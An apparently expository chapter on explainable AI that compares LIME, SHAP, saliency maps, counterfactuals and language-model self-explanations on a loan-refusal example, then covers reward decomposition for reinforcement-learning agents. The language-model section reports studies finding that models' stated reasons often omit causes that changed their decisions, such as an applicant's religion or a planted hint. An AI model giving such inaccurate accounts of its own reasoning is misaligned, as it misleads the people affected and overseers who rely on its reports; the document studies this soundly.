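Early expert systems, programs that gave advice by applying rules written by specialists, explained themselves by displaying an edited record of the rules they had used. According to Gilbert's *Explanation and dialogue*, this helped engineers find mistakes but was of limited value to most users, so researchers began to build explanations into a dialogue. In the early 1990s Alison Cawsey's program EDGE, which Miller describes, kept a record of what each user knew and how expert they were. It updated this record by asking users questions, such as whether they knew a term, and by noting when they asked for clarification. Cawsey tried it informally on a few people.

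More recently, Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues have described explanation as something the two parties construct together. The explainer watches for signs of understanding and adjusts, and the explainee's reactions help determine what gets explained. On this view, the explainer can return from Hilton's second stage to the first, because a follow-up question may show that they have been diagnosing the wrong problem.

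Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, worked out the steps of such a dialogue from real conversations. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot logs, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and transcripts of the US Supreme Court. They labelled each part by hand, for example as a why-question, an explanation or a counter-argument, and looked for the order in which they occurred.

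In the resulting protocol, a dialogue usually begins with a question. The explainer either answers it or asks what the questioner means. After an answer, the questioner can accept it, ask a follow-up question or dispute it. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation. The explainer can concede, object or explain further, and then the two return to the original question. A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.

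Arguments belong in the protocol because explaining and arguing are hard to separate. Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar give the example "The water is hot because the central heating is on". This is an explanation for a listener who already knows that the water is hot, but an argument that it must be hot for a listener who doubts it. Madumal and colleagues found arguments in most kinds of conversation between people but very few in conversations with chatbots. Their chatbot logs are from 2019 or earlier, and people may well argue more with current systems.

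To test the protocol, researchers had 14 people play a computer version of *Ticket to Ride*, a board game in which players compete to claim railway routes between cities. A program predicted each opponent's plans from their moves and their gaze, which an eye tracker recorded. Players could discuss these predictions in a chat window. They thought they were talking to the program, but a researcher in another room was turning its predictions into sentences. In one exchange, the player rejected a prediction and insisted that the opponent was heading for El Paso. The researcher, writing as the program, agreed because the opponent was now looking there.

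Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. The other five broke it because people did two things at once, such as starting an argument while a question was still open. This is good evidence that the protocol can describe such conversations, but the researcher writing the replies was also following it, so half of each conversation was bound to fit. Madumal and colleagues also did not measure whether the dialogues helped players understand the predictions. They left out the final "examination" proposed by the philosopher Douglas Walton, in which the explainer checks the explainee's understanding with new questions, so the explainee only has to say that he or she understands.

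Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, report that most explanation interfaces are still static, though interest in interactive ones, which people can question, is growing. Miller points out that a user can ask a question without words by clicking on part of a picture, and the system can answer by changing the picture.

### Informing and persuading

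An explainer who knows what a listener believes can use that knowledge to inform or to persuade. In the model from Harding and colleagues, the speaker chooses the message that leads to the best result for the listener. The same calculation describes manipulation if the speaker instead chooses the message that leads to the best result for the speaker. For example, a bank that wants to avoid complaints could choose whichever explanation makes applicants least likely to appeal.

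People adjust their explanations to the listener's attitudes and interests as well as to what the listener knows. Todorov, Lalljee and Hirst (2000), in *Communication context, explanation, and social judgment*, asked people to explain a boy's violent behaviour to either a strict or a permissive listener, and the explanations differed between the two. In *Telling what they want to know*, students explained cases of mass murder on a questionnaire that identified the researcher as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist, and they adjusted their explanations to the researcher's apparent interests. This may be harmless, since a personality psychologist probably does want to hear about the killers' personalities. But an AI system that did the same for everyone would give people whichever kind of cause they already favoured, social or personal, and make them more convinced of it.

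The wording of an explanation can persuade even when the cause stays the same. Bertram Malle and colleagues, whose work Miller reviews, compare "She went back because the key is in the house" with "She went back because she thinks the key is in the house". Both give the same reason, but the first suggests that the speaker agrees with her. Similarly, "your income is too low" presents the bank's judgment as a fact, while "the program treats incomes below £30,000 as too low" leaves the applicant free to question the limit.

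Listeners partly guard against this. In an experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw, people read an account of a car accident that included misleading assumptions. They later remembered these as facts if the account came from a bystander, but not if it came from the driver. A system that explains its own decision is like the driver, but users may trust it as they would a bystander because it is a machine.

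Miller's suggestion that a system seeking trust could rank simplicity above likelihood is therefore risky. He argues that people are more likely to understand and accept a simple explanation. That is a good reason to simplify a true explanation, but not to replace it with a less likely one, because the user then trusts the system for a reason that may be false. The explainer should first rule out false explanations, then fit the answer to what the person knows and wants to find out, not to what they would like to hear.

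### The social test

An explanation passes the social test if it depends on what the listener already knows and the listener can ask follow-up questions. To check the first condition, a tester asks about the same decision with the same foil but changes what the listener knows. If the robot tells both the customer and the guard that the short corridor was crowded, it fails, because the guard can see the crowd. It could pass by telling the guard that the parcel is fragile. The robot doesn't need a detailed model of the guard's mind, since it could ask what the guard already knows or offer a choice of questions.

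In the second half of the test, the tester asks a follow-up question, such as "Why does a fragile parcel matter?", and then disputes the answer. A "more" button that only shows a longer version of the same text fails. Madumal's protocol allows a system to concede, but a system that gives way to every objection also fails, because its replies then depend on the user's persistence and the user learns nothing about the decision.

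A flattering system could still pass both halves of the test with false answers. The tester should therefore collect the explanations that different people receive and run the causal test on each one. The customer and the guard can receive different explanations of the same decision, but both must be true.

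## How explanations of classifiers and language models measure up

Suppose a bank's program estimates the risk that an applicant will fail to repay a loan, and refuses anyone whose risk is above 25%. The estimate depends on two inputs:

| | No missed payment in the past year | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £30,000 or more | 5% | 20% |
| Income below £30,000 | 15% | 50% |

An applicant who earns £24,000 and has missed a payment gets an estimate of 50%, so the bank refuses her. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that in the United States, the law would require the bank to give her reasons. A real credit program has many more inputs, and its rule is usually too complicated to print as a table, so researchers have developed general methods for explaining such decisions.

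### Five explanations of one refusal

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the program near one case. It makes many altered copies of the application, runs the program on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The explanation is the list of weights, one for each input.

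SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the method as treating the inputs as players and dividing among them the gap between the model's estimate for the applicant and the average estimate. Each input's share is the change it makes to the estimate when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs.

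For simplicity, suppose we start from one person with a good income and no missed payment, whose risk is 5%. Adding the low income first raises the risk by 10 points, to 15%. Adding it after the missed payment raises the risk by 30 points, from 20% to 50%. The low income's share is the average of the two, 20 points. The missed payment adds 15 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, so its share is 25. The two shares add up to the 45-point gap between 5% and 50%.

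A saliency map shows which parts of an input the output is most sensitive to, typically by colouring the pixels of a picture. Many versions measure sensitivity by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one number in the input changes slightly. For the loan application, the map would colour the boxes on the form.

A counterfactual example is an altered application that the program would have approved, usually the one closest to the original. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed using such examples to explain automated decisions. The applicant might read that the bank would have approved her loan if she had earned £30,000.

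If the bank uses a language model to make the decision, the applicant can also ask the model why it refused her. The model's own explanation may be its answer to her question or its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it wrote before deciding.

### The foil inside a baseline

The person with a good income and no missed payment served as the baseline, the case with which SHAP compares the applicant. Two of her neighbours, both of whom the bank approved, would give different results:

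| Baseline | Baseline's risk | Share of low income | Share of missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good income, no missed payment | 5% | 20 points | 25 points |
| Good income, missed payment | 20% | 30 points | 0 |
| Low income, no missed payment | 15% | 0 | 35 points |

Each row is a correct answer to a different question. A baseline is therefore a foil, but software usually sets it without asking the applicant whom she is comparing herself with. Merrick and Taly (2019) made this point in *The Explanation Game* and proposed letting the person asking choose the baseline. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also interprets Shapley values as contrastive statements, drawing on Miller and Lipton.

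Merrick and Taly compared a borrower with two different groups to explain a prediction by a model trained on data from the lender Lending Club. The borrower had a high income, but the model put his risk of default at 28%, high enough for him to be refused a loan. When they compared him with all applicants, his income, his credit score and his debts relative to income each scored 0.00. When they compared him only with accepted applicants, the scores were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of accounts he had recently opened had the highest score in both comparisons, but someone who saw only the first set of scores would think the other three factors had no effect on the prediction.

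Averaging the results over many baselines does not remove the problem. In a model of bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day was the most important input in over 60% of the individual comparisons, but its average score was close to zero because its positive and negative effects cancelled out. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that drawing a new sample of baselines can also change the explanation of the same decision by the same program.

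Some saliency methods have baselines too. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input, and *FRInGe* (2026) notes that different baselines can produce qualitatively different explanations. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which deals with models of physical systems, recommends reporting the baseline with the scores because changing the baseline changes the question being answered. Reporting it would at least show the applicant which question the bank had answered.

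LIME and simple gradients fail the contrastive test because they have no comparison case, so they give her the same weights whichever neighbour she asks about. A counterfactual example passes if she can choose the outcome, such as full approval or a smaller loan, but it does not explain how her application differed from a neighbour's. She can include any of these comparison cases in a question to a language model, so its answers can at least have the right form.

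### What changing the inputs shows

All the methods except the language model's own account rely on how the program's output varies with its inputs, but whether they pass the causal test depends largely on the size of the change they consider. The applicant's risk stays at 50% for any income up to £29,999 and drops to 20% at £30,000. The gradient at her income of £24,000 is therefore zero, so a simple saliency map would leave her income blank. LIME would also give income no weight if its altered copies changed her income by only £2,000 or £3,000, but it would give income a large weight if they changed it by £10,000. Integrated gradients would give income a score of zero here too, because the risk changes in a single jump and the gradient is zero everywhere else. It can do better when the risk falls steeply but smoothly, because its path can cover the whole drop.

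Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, call this dependence on the size of the change the problem of curvature. A second problem they raise is that inputs can depend on each other. A missed payment adds 15 points to the risk of someone with a good income and 35 points for someone with a low one, so no single weight is right for both. They compare local approximations to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Experts can use an approximation safely if they know where it fails, but a loan applicant usually doesn't know this.

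SHAP takes account of such combinations, but its scores are easy to misread. An income of £30,000 would reduce the applicant's risk to 20% and get her the loan, yet she may conclude from her scores that earning more would not help. In the first comparison, SHAP assigns 20 points to her low income, and if she subtracts those from 50%, she gets 30%, which is still above the bank's limit.

Some versions of SHAP give credit to inputs that the program doesn't use. Merrick and Taly imagined a removal company whose program hires anyone male, whether or not they can lift heavy loads. In their data, all the good lifters were men. The original definition of SHAP fills in missing inputs with values typical of similar people, so it treated lifting ability as a sign of being male and gave the two inputs equal scores. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the program used lifting ability. KernelSHAP,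 a common version that fills in missing inputs without regard to the known ones, correctly gave lifting ability a score of zero.

A counterfactual example does better, because anyone can run the program on the altered application and see whether it approves the loan. But this only tests a change to the application form. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under European data protection law, includes a typical example in which a higher current-account balance would have earned the applicant a good credit rating, with "all other things as above".

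In practice, changing one thing often changes others. Suppose the bank's program also adds 15 percentage points to the risk of anyone who has been in their job for less than a year. The applicant has been in hers for four years, and she moves to a new one that pays £30,000. The higher income lowers her risk to 20%, but the new job raises it to 35%, so the bank refuses her again. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) warns against deriving advice from counterfactual examples without considering how changes in the world affect one another. This warning is hard to follow because nobody has a complete causal model of an applicant's life, so *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) proposes working with probabilities.

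### Whether language models report their reasons

A language model can explain its decision without checking what it would decide if the input were changed, so researchers have to test whether the explanation is true. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. Another model wrote two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's religion. The researchers looked for attributes that changed the models' decisions but that the models seldom gave as a reason.

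Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion. When changing an applicant's religion changed the decision, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by his creditworthiness in the other. Five of the seven models favoured women by between 1.5 and 2.8 points, usually without mentioning gender. These effects are small, so most refusals would have been the same regardless of the applicant's religion or gender. But an applicant whose refusal did depend on her religion would probably have been given a plausible explanation about her debts instead.

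Other researchers introduce the cause themselves. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young cites earlier tests that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

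The higher figures are encouraging, but they describe the models' reasoning, which a bank's customer may never see. A simpler keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. The rates also depend on how the responses are classified, and differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when three methods were applied to the same responses.

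Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that such tests look only for failures and miss what explanations get right. In their test, a second model sees a decision and predicts what the first model will decide in a similar case, once with the first model's explanation and once without it. They then calculate:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

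A gain of 100% means the explanation removed every error, and 0% means it did not help. Average gains ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, on subjects such as heart disease and income.

This is good evidence that the explanations contain useful information, but weaker evidence that they report the model's own reasons. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the replacement worked nearly as well. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Most of the benefit apparently came from having a reasonable argument for the answer, regardless of which model produced it.

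Between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

An applicant could instead ask the model what would have changed its decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, put this question to seven models after each had predicted people's incomes from their age and education. The models' suggested changes reversed the prediction 97% of the time, but they were usually much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the suggestions reversed the prediction. A model like this might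 tell the applicant that £26,000 would have been enough, then refuse her at that amount. The study tested models from 2025 and earlier, but the more capable ones were not clearly better at the task.

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small language models how each of 12 inputs would affect their predictions of loan repayment. When the models also gave a reason, their answers matched their SHAP values for three to eight inputs, while guessing would match about four. This is weaker evidence, because the question was about inputs in general and SHAP is an imperfect standard of truth.

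Some researchers instead edit a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes, while others make the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that these two kinds of faithfulness are related but asymmetric. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give different answers and explanations each time it runs, so a single run is weak evidence. For now, a bank should treat a language model's explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing details in the application.

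### Short lists and selected causes

Software often shows only the largest few scores from LIME or SHAP, which may not be the ones relevant to the question. Suppose the applicant asks why the bank refused her when it approved a neighbour who had also missed a payment. With the first baseline, SHAP would put her missed payment at the top, with 25 points against 20 for her income. With that neighbour as the baseline, the missed payment would score zero and the list would contain only her income. SHAP can therefore pass the selection test, but only if the baseline matches the question. A saliency map fails the test because it marks parts of the input by the size of their scores, whatever the question.

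A short list can also leave out a lot. In a credit model that *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines, the top five inputs accounted for 67.4% of the total SHAP scores, and it took eight to reach 80%. LIME and SHAP produced mostly the same top ten inputs but in a different order. Owning a home ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. A bank that gave customers only the top reason would therefore give a different one depending on which method it used.

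Counterfactual examples are short because they show only the smallest change that would alter the decision, but someone has to define "smallest". The applicant could have got the loan either by earning £6,000 more or by not missing the payment. A method that counts making the payment as the smaller change will cite something she can no longer alter. It would be better to let her mark which inputs she can change.

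A language model can choose reasons to suit the question, as people do. In the loan experiment, though, the models left out some reasons that had changed the decision.

### Answering the applicant, and testing the answer

SHAP scores, saliency maps and counterfactual examples are usually shown as fixed displays that are the same for the applicant and an auditor. In that form, they fail the social test. LIME's display fails too, although Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a simplified model is like a do-it-yourself kit. An expert can use it to work out what would happen if the applicant's income were higher, as long as the case stays close to the original.

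A language model can ask what the applicant already knows and answer her follow-up questions, so it is the only one of the five that can pass the social test without extra software. It can also use this ability to put another method's results into words. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (2026) tested this for lending and concluded that language models are better suited to narrating scores that someone can audit than to replacing the method that produces them. This seems sensible, though the narration will have the same baseline as the scores.

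Few researchers test whether these explanations help people. Suh and colleagues found that only 0.7% of papers tested explanations on people. Even if the true share were ten times that, it would be only 7%. The user studies they found were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not give the number of participants, and some relied on two or three experts. Many used criteria such as a yes-or-no question about whether people thought the method was explainable.

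One of the more careful recent tests suggests that this gap matters. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review cases about fraud, credit and other risks. The reviewers saw the program's score either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values. Across 3,735 reviews, no version reliably made decisions more accurate, but three made the reviewers clearly more confident.

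Automated measures of quality did not predict which explanations people found clear. The version with the most concentrated scores, which also changed most when the program's decision changed, was one of three that people tended to rate as confusing. The participants were reviewing cases, so the results may differ for an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her.

| Method | Contrastive test | Causal test | Selection test | Social test |
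|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Fails | Partly passes, close to the case | Fails, ranks by size | Fails, though experts can ask "what if" |
| SHAP | Passes if the user chooses the baseline | Partly passes, depending on the version | Passes if the baseline fits the question | Fails |
| Saliency map | Fails, unless the user can set a baseline | Partly passes, but can miss large changes | Fails, ranks by size | Fails |
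| Counterfactual example | Passes for other outcomes, not other people | Passes for the program's inputs, not for life | Partly passes, short but chosen by distance | Fails |
| Language model's own account | Can pass | Unreliable | Partly passes, but may omit real causes | Can pass |

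## Reward decomposition: comparing actions by the kinds of reward they promise

Engineers can use LIME or SHAP to find out which of the delivery robot's sensor readings favoured the long corridor, but not which kinds of reward that route was expected to bring. The robot's Q-values don't show this either, because each one combines every kind of reward in a single number.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) solves this by keeping the kinds of reward separate throughout training. Designers often build a reward function from several parts anyway, but the agent normally receives only the total. OpenAI's reward function for the video game Dota 2, for example, added up more than ten parts, including kills, deaths and net worth.

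### One Q-value for each type of reward

With reward decomposition, the agent receives a list of numbers at each step, called a reward vector. Each number is the reward of one type. If R_c(s, a) is the reward of type c for taking action a in state s, the total reward is:

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

The agent still tries to collect as much total reward as possible, but for each type it learns a separate Q-value, Q_c(s, a), which counts only rewards of that type. These values add up to the ordinary Q-value:

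Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

This holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but only if every Q_c describes the same policy.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer uses five types of reward. The robot loses safety points for collisions and gains delivery points for bringing the parcel promptly and undamaged. It gains smoothness points for driving steadily, and loses points for the energy and time it uses. In front of the crowded corridor, its Q-values are:

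| Type | Long corridor | Short corridor | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −1 | −9 | −1 |
| Delivery | 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Smoothness | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Energy | −8 | −2 | −4 |
| Time | −6 | −3 | −7 |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 3 |

The robot takes the long corridor because it has the highest total. The short corridor and waiting have equally low totals, but their separate values show that the short corridor is dangerous, while waiting mainly harms the delivery.

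### Learning the separate values

Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three methods for learning these values. All three correct the estimate for each type after every step, using a version of the Q-learning rule:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α[r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a)]

The methods differ only in a′, the action that the rule assumes the agent will take next:

| Method | Assumed next action | Policy that the values describe |
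|---|---|---|
| HRA (hybrid reward architecture) | The best action for type c alone | A different policy for each type |
| drSARSA (decomposed reward SARSA) | The action the agent really takes next in training | The training policy, including random exploration |
| drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning) | The action with the highest total Q-value | The greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest total |

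A trained agent normally follows the greedy policy, so an explanation of its choices needs values that describe this policy.

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, designed HRA to speed up learning, not to explain anything. In a game where the agent collects fruit, they gave each of the ten possible fruit locations its own type of reward. Each Q-value then depended on only a few features of the game, which made it easier to learn. HRA went on to beat human players at *Ms. Pac-Man*, though van Seijen and colleagues acknowledged that its totals do not generally lead to the best possible policy.

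Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show what can go wrong. Suppose a robot stands between two parcels, each worth 10 points, and its trip ends when it picks up either one. With a discount factor of 0.9, HRA values standing still for one step at 9 for each parcel, since the robot could pick that parcel up next. These add up to 18, compared with 10 for picking up a parcel now, so the robot stands still. The values are the same at the next step, and it never moves. The true value of waiting a step is 9, because the robot can pick up only one parcel.

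Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. They compare it to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it cannot decide whether to eat or drink. The robot, however, would get stuck even if one parcel were worth somewhat more than the other. The player also got stuck in their maze game, Pac-Boy. With a discount factor of 0.9, it went to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came too close. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 solved the problem, but it also gave distant rewards very little weight.

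drSARSA avoids this mistake because it uses the same next action for every type. It comes from Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, who built an agent out of simpler subagents, each with its own reward function. However, an agent in training sometimes acts at random in order to explore, and drSARSA's values include the results of these random moves. Suppose the long corridor passes a staircase. A robot in training might occasionally roll down the stairs, which would lower the corridor's safety value even if the trained robot always stays clear of them.

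Exploring less does not solve this problem. To explain why the robot didn't take the short corridor, we need an accurate value for taking it, and the robot can only learn that value by trying the corridor often enough.

drQ lets the agent explore but assumes in its updates that the agent will take the best action overall from then on. Other researchers had already used this rule for teams of agents, and Laroche and colleagues had shown that the totals reach their optimal values if the learner for each type can see the full state. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the separate values also become correct. An explanation depends on this, since wrong values for safety and delivery could still add up to the right total.

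The usual proof that Q-learning converges relies on each update bringing the estimates closer to a fixed target. With drQ, the action with the highest total can keep changing early in training, which also changes the targets for each type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the usual argument applies after a finite number of updates. Their proof covers agents that store a separate number for each action in each state, keep trying every action in every state, and reduce their learning rate at a suitable pace. It does not cover neural networks, which a real robot would probably need.

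They therefore tested a neural-network version, drDQN. Later researchers have used similar methods. RD² also uses the best overall action in its updates, and *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares it with HRA. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends separate values to actor–critic methods, which learn a policy alongside the values.

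### Phantom gold in Cliffworld

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared the three methods in Cliffworld, a small grid containing cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasures. Gold is worth 10 points, the treasures are worth 1 and 15, and the agent loses 10 points if it falls off a cliff. The game ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. The best policy is to go around the cliffs to the larger treasure while avoiding the monster. Because the grid is small, the researchers could calculate the correct Q-values and compare them with those the agents had learned.

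Over five training runs, the neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA found the best policy and learned separate values with almost no error. HRA did not find that policy, and its values remained far from correct.

HRA's agent did reach the square directly below the treasure. It only had to move up, but it moved right into a wall and stayed there until the game ended. The separate values showed that HRA predicted about the right reward for the treasure, but also predicted a reward for gold after every action except moving up. HRA calculated its gold values as if the agent would go back for the gold in the cliffs, and its treasure values as if it would take the treasure. Moving into the wall left both options open, but taking the treasure would have ended the game. An explanation that cited the gold would have described HRA's calculation accurately, even though the agent never collected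 any gold.

This is good evidence against using HRA for explanations. It doesn't show that drQ is better than drSARSA, since both learned nearly correct values. The reason to prefer drQ is theoretical, and the difference should matter most where a random move can greatly reduce the reward.

### Reward differences and the shortest sufficient list

A reward difference explanation, or RDX, subtracts the Q-values of one action from those of another, type by type:

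Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for preferring a₁ to a₂, and a negative difference is a reason against it. For the delivery robot, the differences are:

| Type | Long corridor minus short corridor | Long corridor minus waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | +8 | 0 |
| Delivery | +5 | +9 |
| Smoothness | +1 | −1 |
| Energy | −6 | −4 |
| Time | −3 | +1 |
| Total | +5 | +5 |

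Five differences are easy to read, but a reward function with dozens of types would produce a long list. A minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, shortens it to two sets. MSX⁺ contains the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. MSX⁻ contains the fewest disadvantages needed to show why every advantage in MSX⁺ is necessary. Juozapaitis and colleagues define them in four steps:

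1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. The result is the disadvantage, d.
2. MSX⁺ is the smallest set of types whose differences add up to more than d.
3. Add up the differences in MSX⁺ and subtract the smallest of them. The result is the just-insufficient advantage, v.
4. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of types whose negative differences add up to more than v in size.

In symbols:

d = Σ |Δ_c| over all types with Δ_c < 0  
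MSX⁺ = the smallest set M for which Σ Δ_c over M > d  
v = Σ Δ_c over MSX⁺ − the smallest Δ_c in MSX⁺  
MSX⁻ = the smallest set M for which Σ (−Δ_c) over M > v

If several sets are equally small, the method picks the one with the largest sum. A program can find MSX⁺ quickly by starting with the largest advantage and adding the next largest until the sum exceeds d.

Suppose someone asks why the robot did not take the short corridor. The long corridor loses 6 more points for energy and 3 more for time, so d is 9. Its safety advantage of 8 does not exceed 9, but safety and delivery together come to 13, so MSX⁺ is safety and delivery. Removing delivery, the smaller of the two, leaves an advantage of 8, so v is 8. Energy alone does not exceed 8, but energy and time together come to 9, so MSX⁻ is energy and time. In words, the long corridor is safer and better for the delivery, which together outweigh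 the extra energy and time.

If the question is why the robot did not wait, the disadvantages are 1 point for smoothness and 4 for energy, so d is 5. Delivery alone outweighs them with 9 points, so MSX⁺ contains only delivery. Removing delivery leaves no points, so v is 0 and either disadvantage would exceed it. The method chooses the larger one, so MSX⁻ contains only energy. The answer is now that the long corridor's advantage for the delivery outweighs the extra energy.

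How much an MSX shortens the list depends on the decision. If every advantage is needed to outweigh the disadvantages, MSX⁺ includes all the advantages. If an action is better in every respect, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty to show that there was no trade-off. Someone who wants to know what made the action better then has to look at the RDX.

*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) had introduced RDX and an earlier version of MSX that listed only advantages. Its agent collected fruit on a grid where lightning could strike. There were nine types of reward, one for each of eight fruits and one for lightning. In one state, moving right rather than up had total disadvantages of 0.20, which took three fruits, together worth 0.22, to outweigh. Moving right rather than left needed only one fruit, worth 0.14 against disadvantages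 of 0.12. One type was enough for the vast majority of action pairs. This is encouraging, though the game was simple and most of its reward types were similar.

Ten years earlier, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) had set a stricter standard in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*. Each explanation had to prove that the recommended action was better than every alternative, even if everything left out of the explanation took its worst possible value. In a program that advised students on courses, 134 of 182 explanations needed one item and the other 48 needed two. In a program that helped people with dementia wash their hands, explanations needed between two and six items, out of a possible 19.

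Erwig and colleagues point out that an action may beat different alternatives for different reasons, so a proof that it beats them all has to include every reason. Comparing the action with a single foil avoids this, a benefit Lipton called "sufficiency on the cheap". MSX also uses the disadvantages the agent predicts instead of assuming the worst, which further shortens the list of reasons.

### Contrast with another action or another strategy

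RDX and MSX pass the contrastive test when the foil is another action in the same state, because they cite differences between the fact and the foil. The robot's explanation cites safety and delivery when the foil is the short corridor, but only delivery when the foil is waiting. Lipton left open what an explanation should say when some differences count against the outcome. An RDX lists all of these differences, while an MSX includes only enough of them to show why the advantages it cites were needed.

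*BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents, also adopts Lipton's Difference Condition as the standard for contrastive answers. But RDX compares two actions in one state, so it cannot represent the foil in a question that compares two states, such as "Why did the robot take the long corridor today when it took the short one yesterday?"

Even a question about another action can be ambiguous. In an RDX, "wait" means the robot waits for one step and then follows its usual policy. If the short corridor is still crowded, that policy may send it down the long one. Someone who asks "Why didn't it wait?" more likely means "Why didn't it wait until the crowd had cleared and then take the short corridor?" That foil is a whole strategy, which the robot's Q-values don't describe.

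Comparing strategies requires an estimate of how much reward of each type the alternative would earn. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, do this for a robot that chooses a route through a building. The robot has to arrive quickly and avoid collisions and disturbing people in private areas. For each of these aims, their program looks for another complete plan that does better on that aim. The search covers only plans that cannot be improved on one aim without doing worse on another. The robot then explains the trade-off, for example that another plan would save 5 minutes but lead to 0.4 more collisions on average.

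These explanations are contrastive, but the program chooses the foils. They show other reasonable plans, which might not include the one the user had in mind. The program also needs a complete model of the building and the chances of a collision, which a robot that learns by trial and error usually doesn't have.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets users describe the foil in ordinary language. The agent it explains controls two pumps to keep the water in a system of tanks at set levels. A user can ask what would happen if one pump stayed at a certain voltage for several minutes, if the agent behaved more "conservatively", or if a simple on-off controller replaced it. For the on-off controller, a language model writes the program, and a second model checks that it does what the user asked. A simulator then shows how the tanks would respond and how much reward each strategy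 would earn.

For "conservative" behaviour, the system adjusts the agent's actions with the formula:

new voltage = previous new voltage + α(agent's voltage − previous new voltage)

If α is 0.3, the voltage moves only 30% of the way towards the agent's choice at each step. This is a sensible interpretation of "conservative", but a user might have meant keeping the tanks well below their limits, so the system should tell the user how it interpreted the word. The system also needs a simulator, and Kim and colleagues tested it on only one system of tanks.

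The timing of rewards can also distinguish two strategies. Splitting rewards by type doesn't show when the agent expects to receive them. The robot's delivery value could fall because the robot expects to deliver late or because it might not deliver at all. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) therefore splits the expected reward by time as well as by type.

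### Selection by size

RDX and MSX only partly meet the selection standard. They leave out even large rewards when these are the same for both actions, because the difference is zero. MSX also shortens the list where possible. But it selects among the remaining differences by size alone, whereas people also look for what is abnormal.

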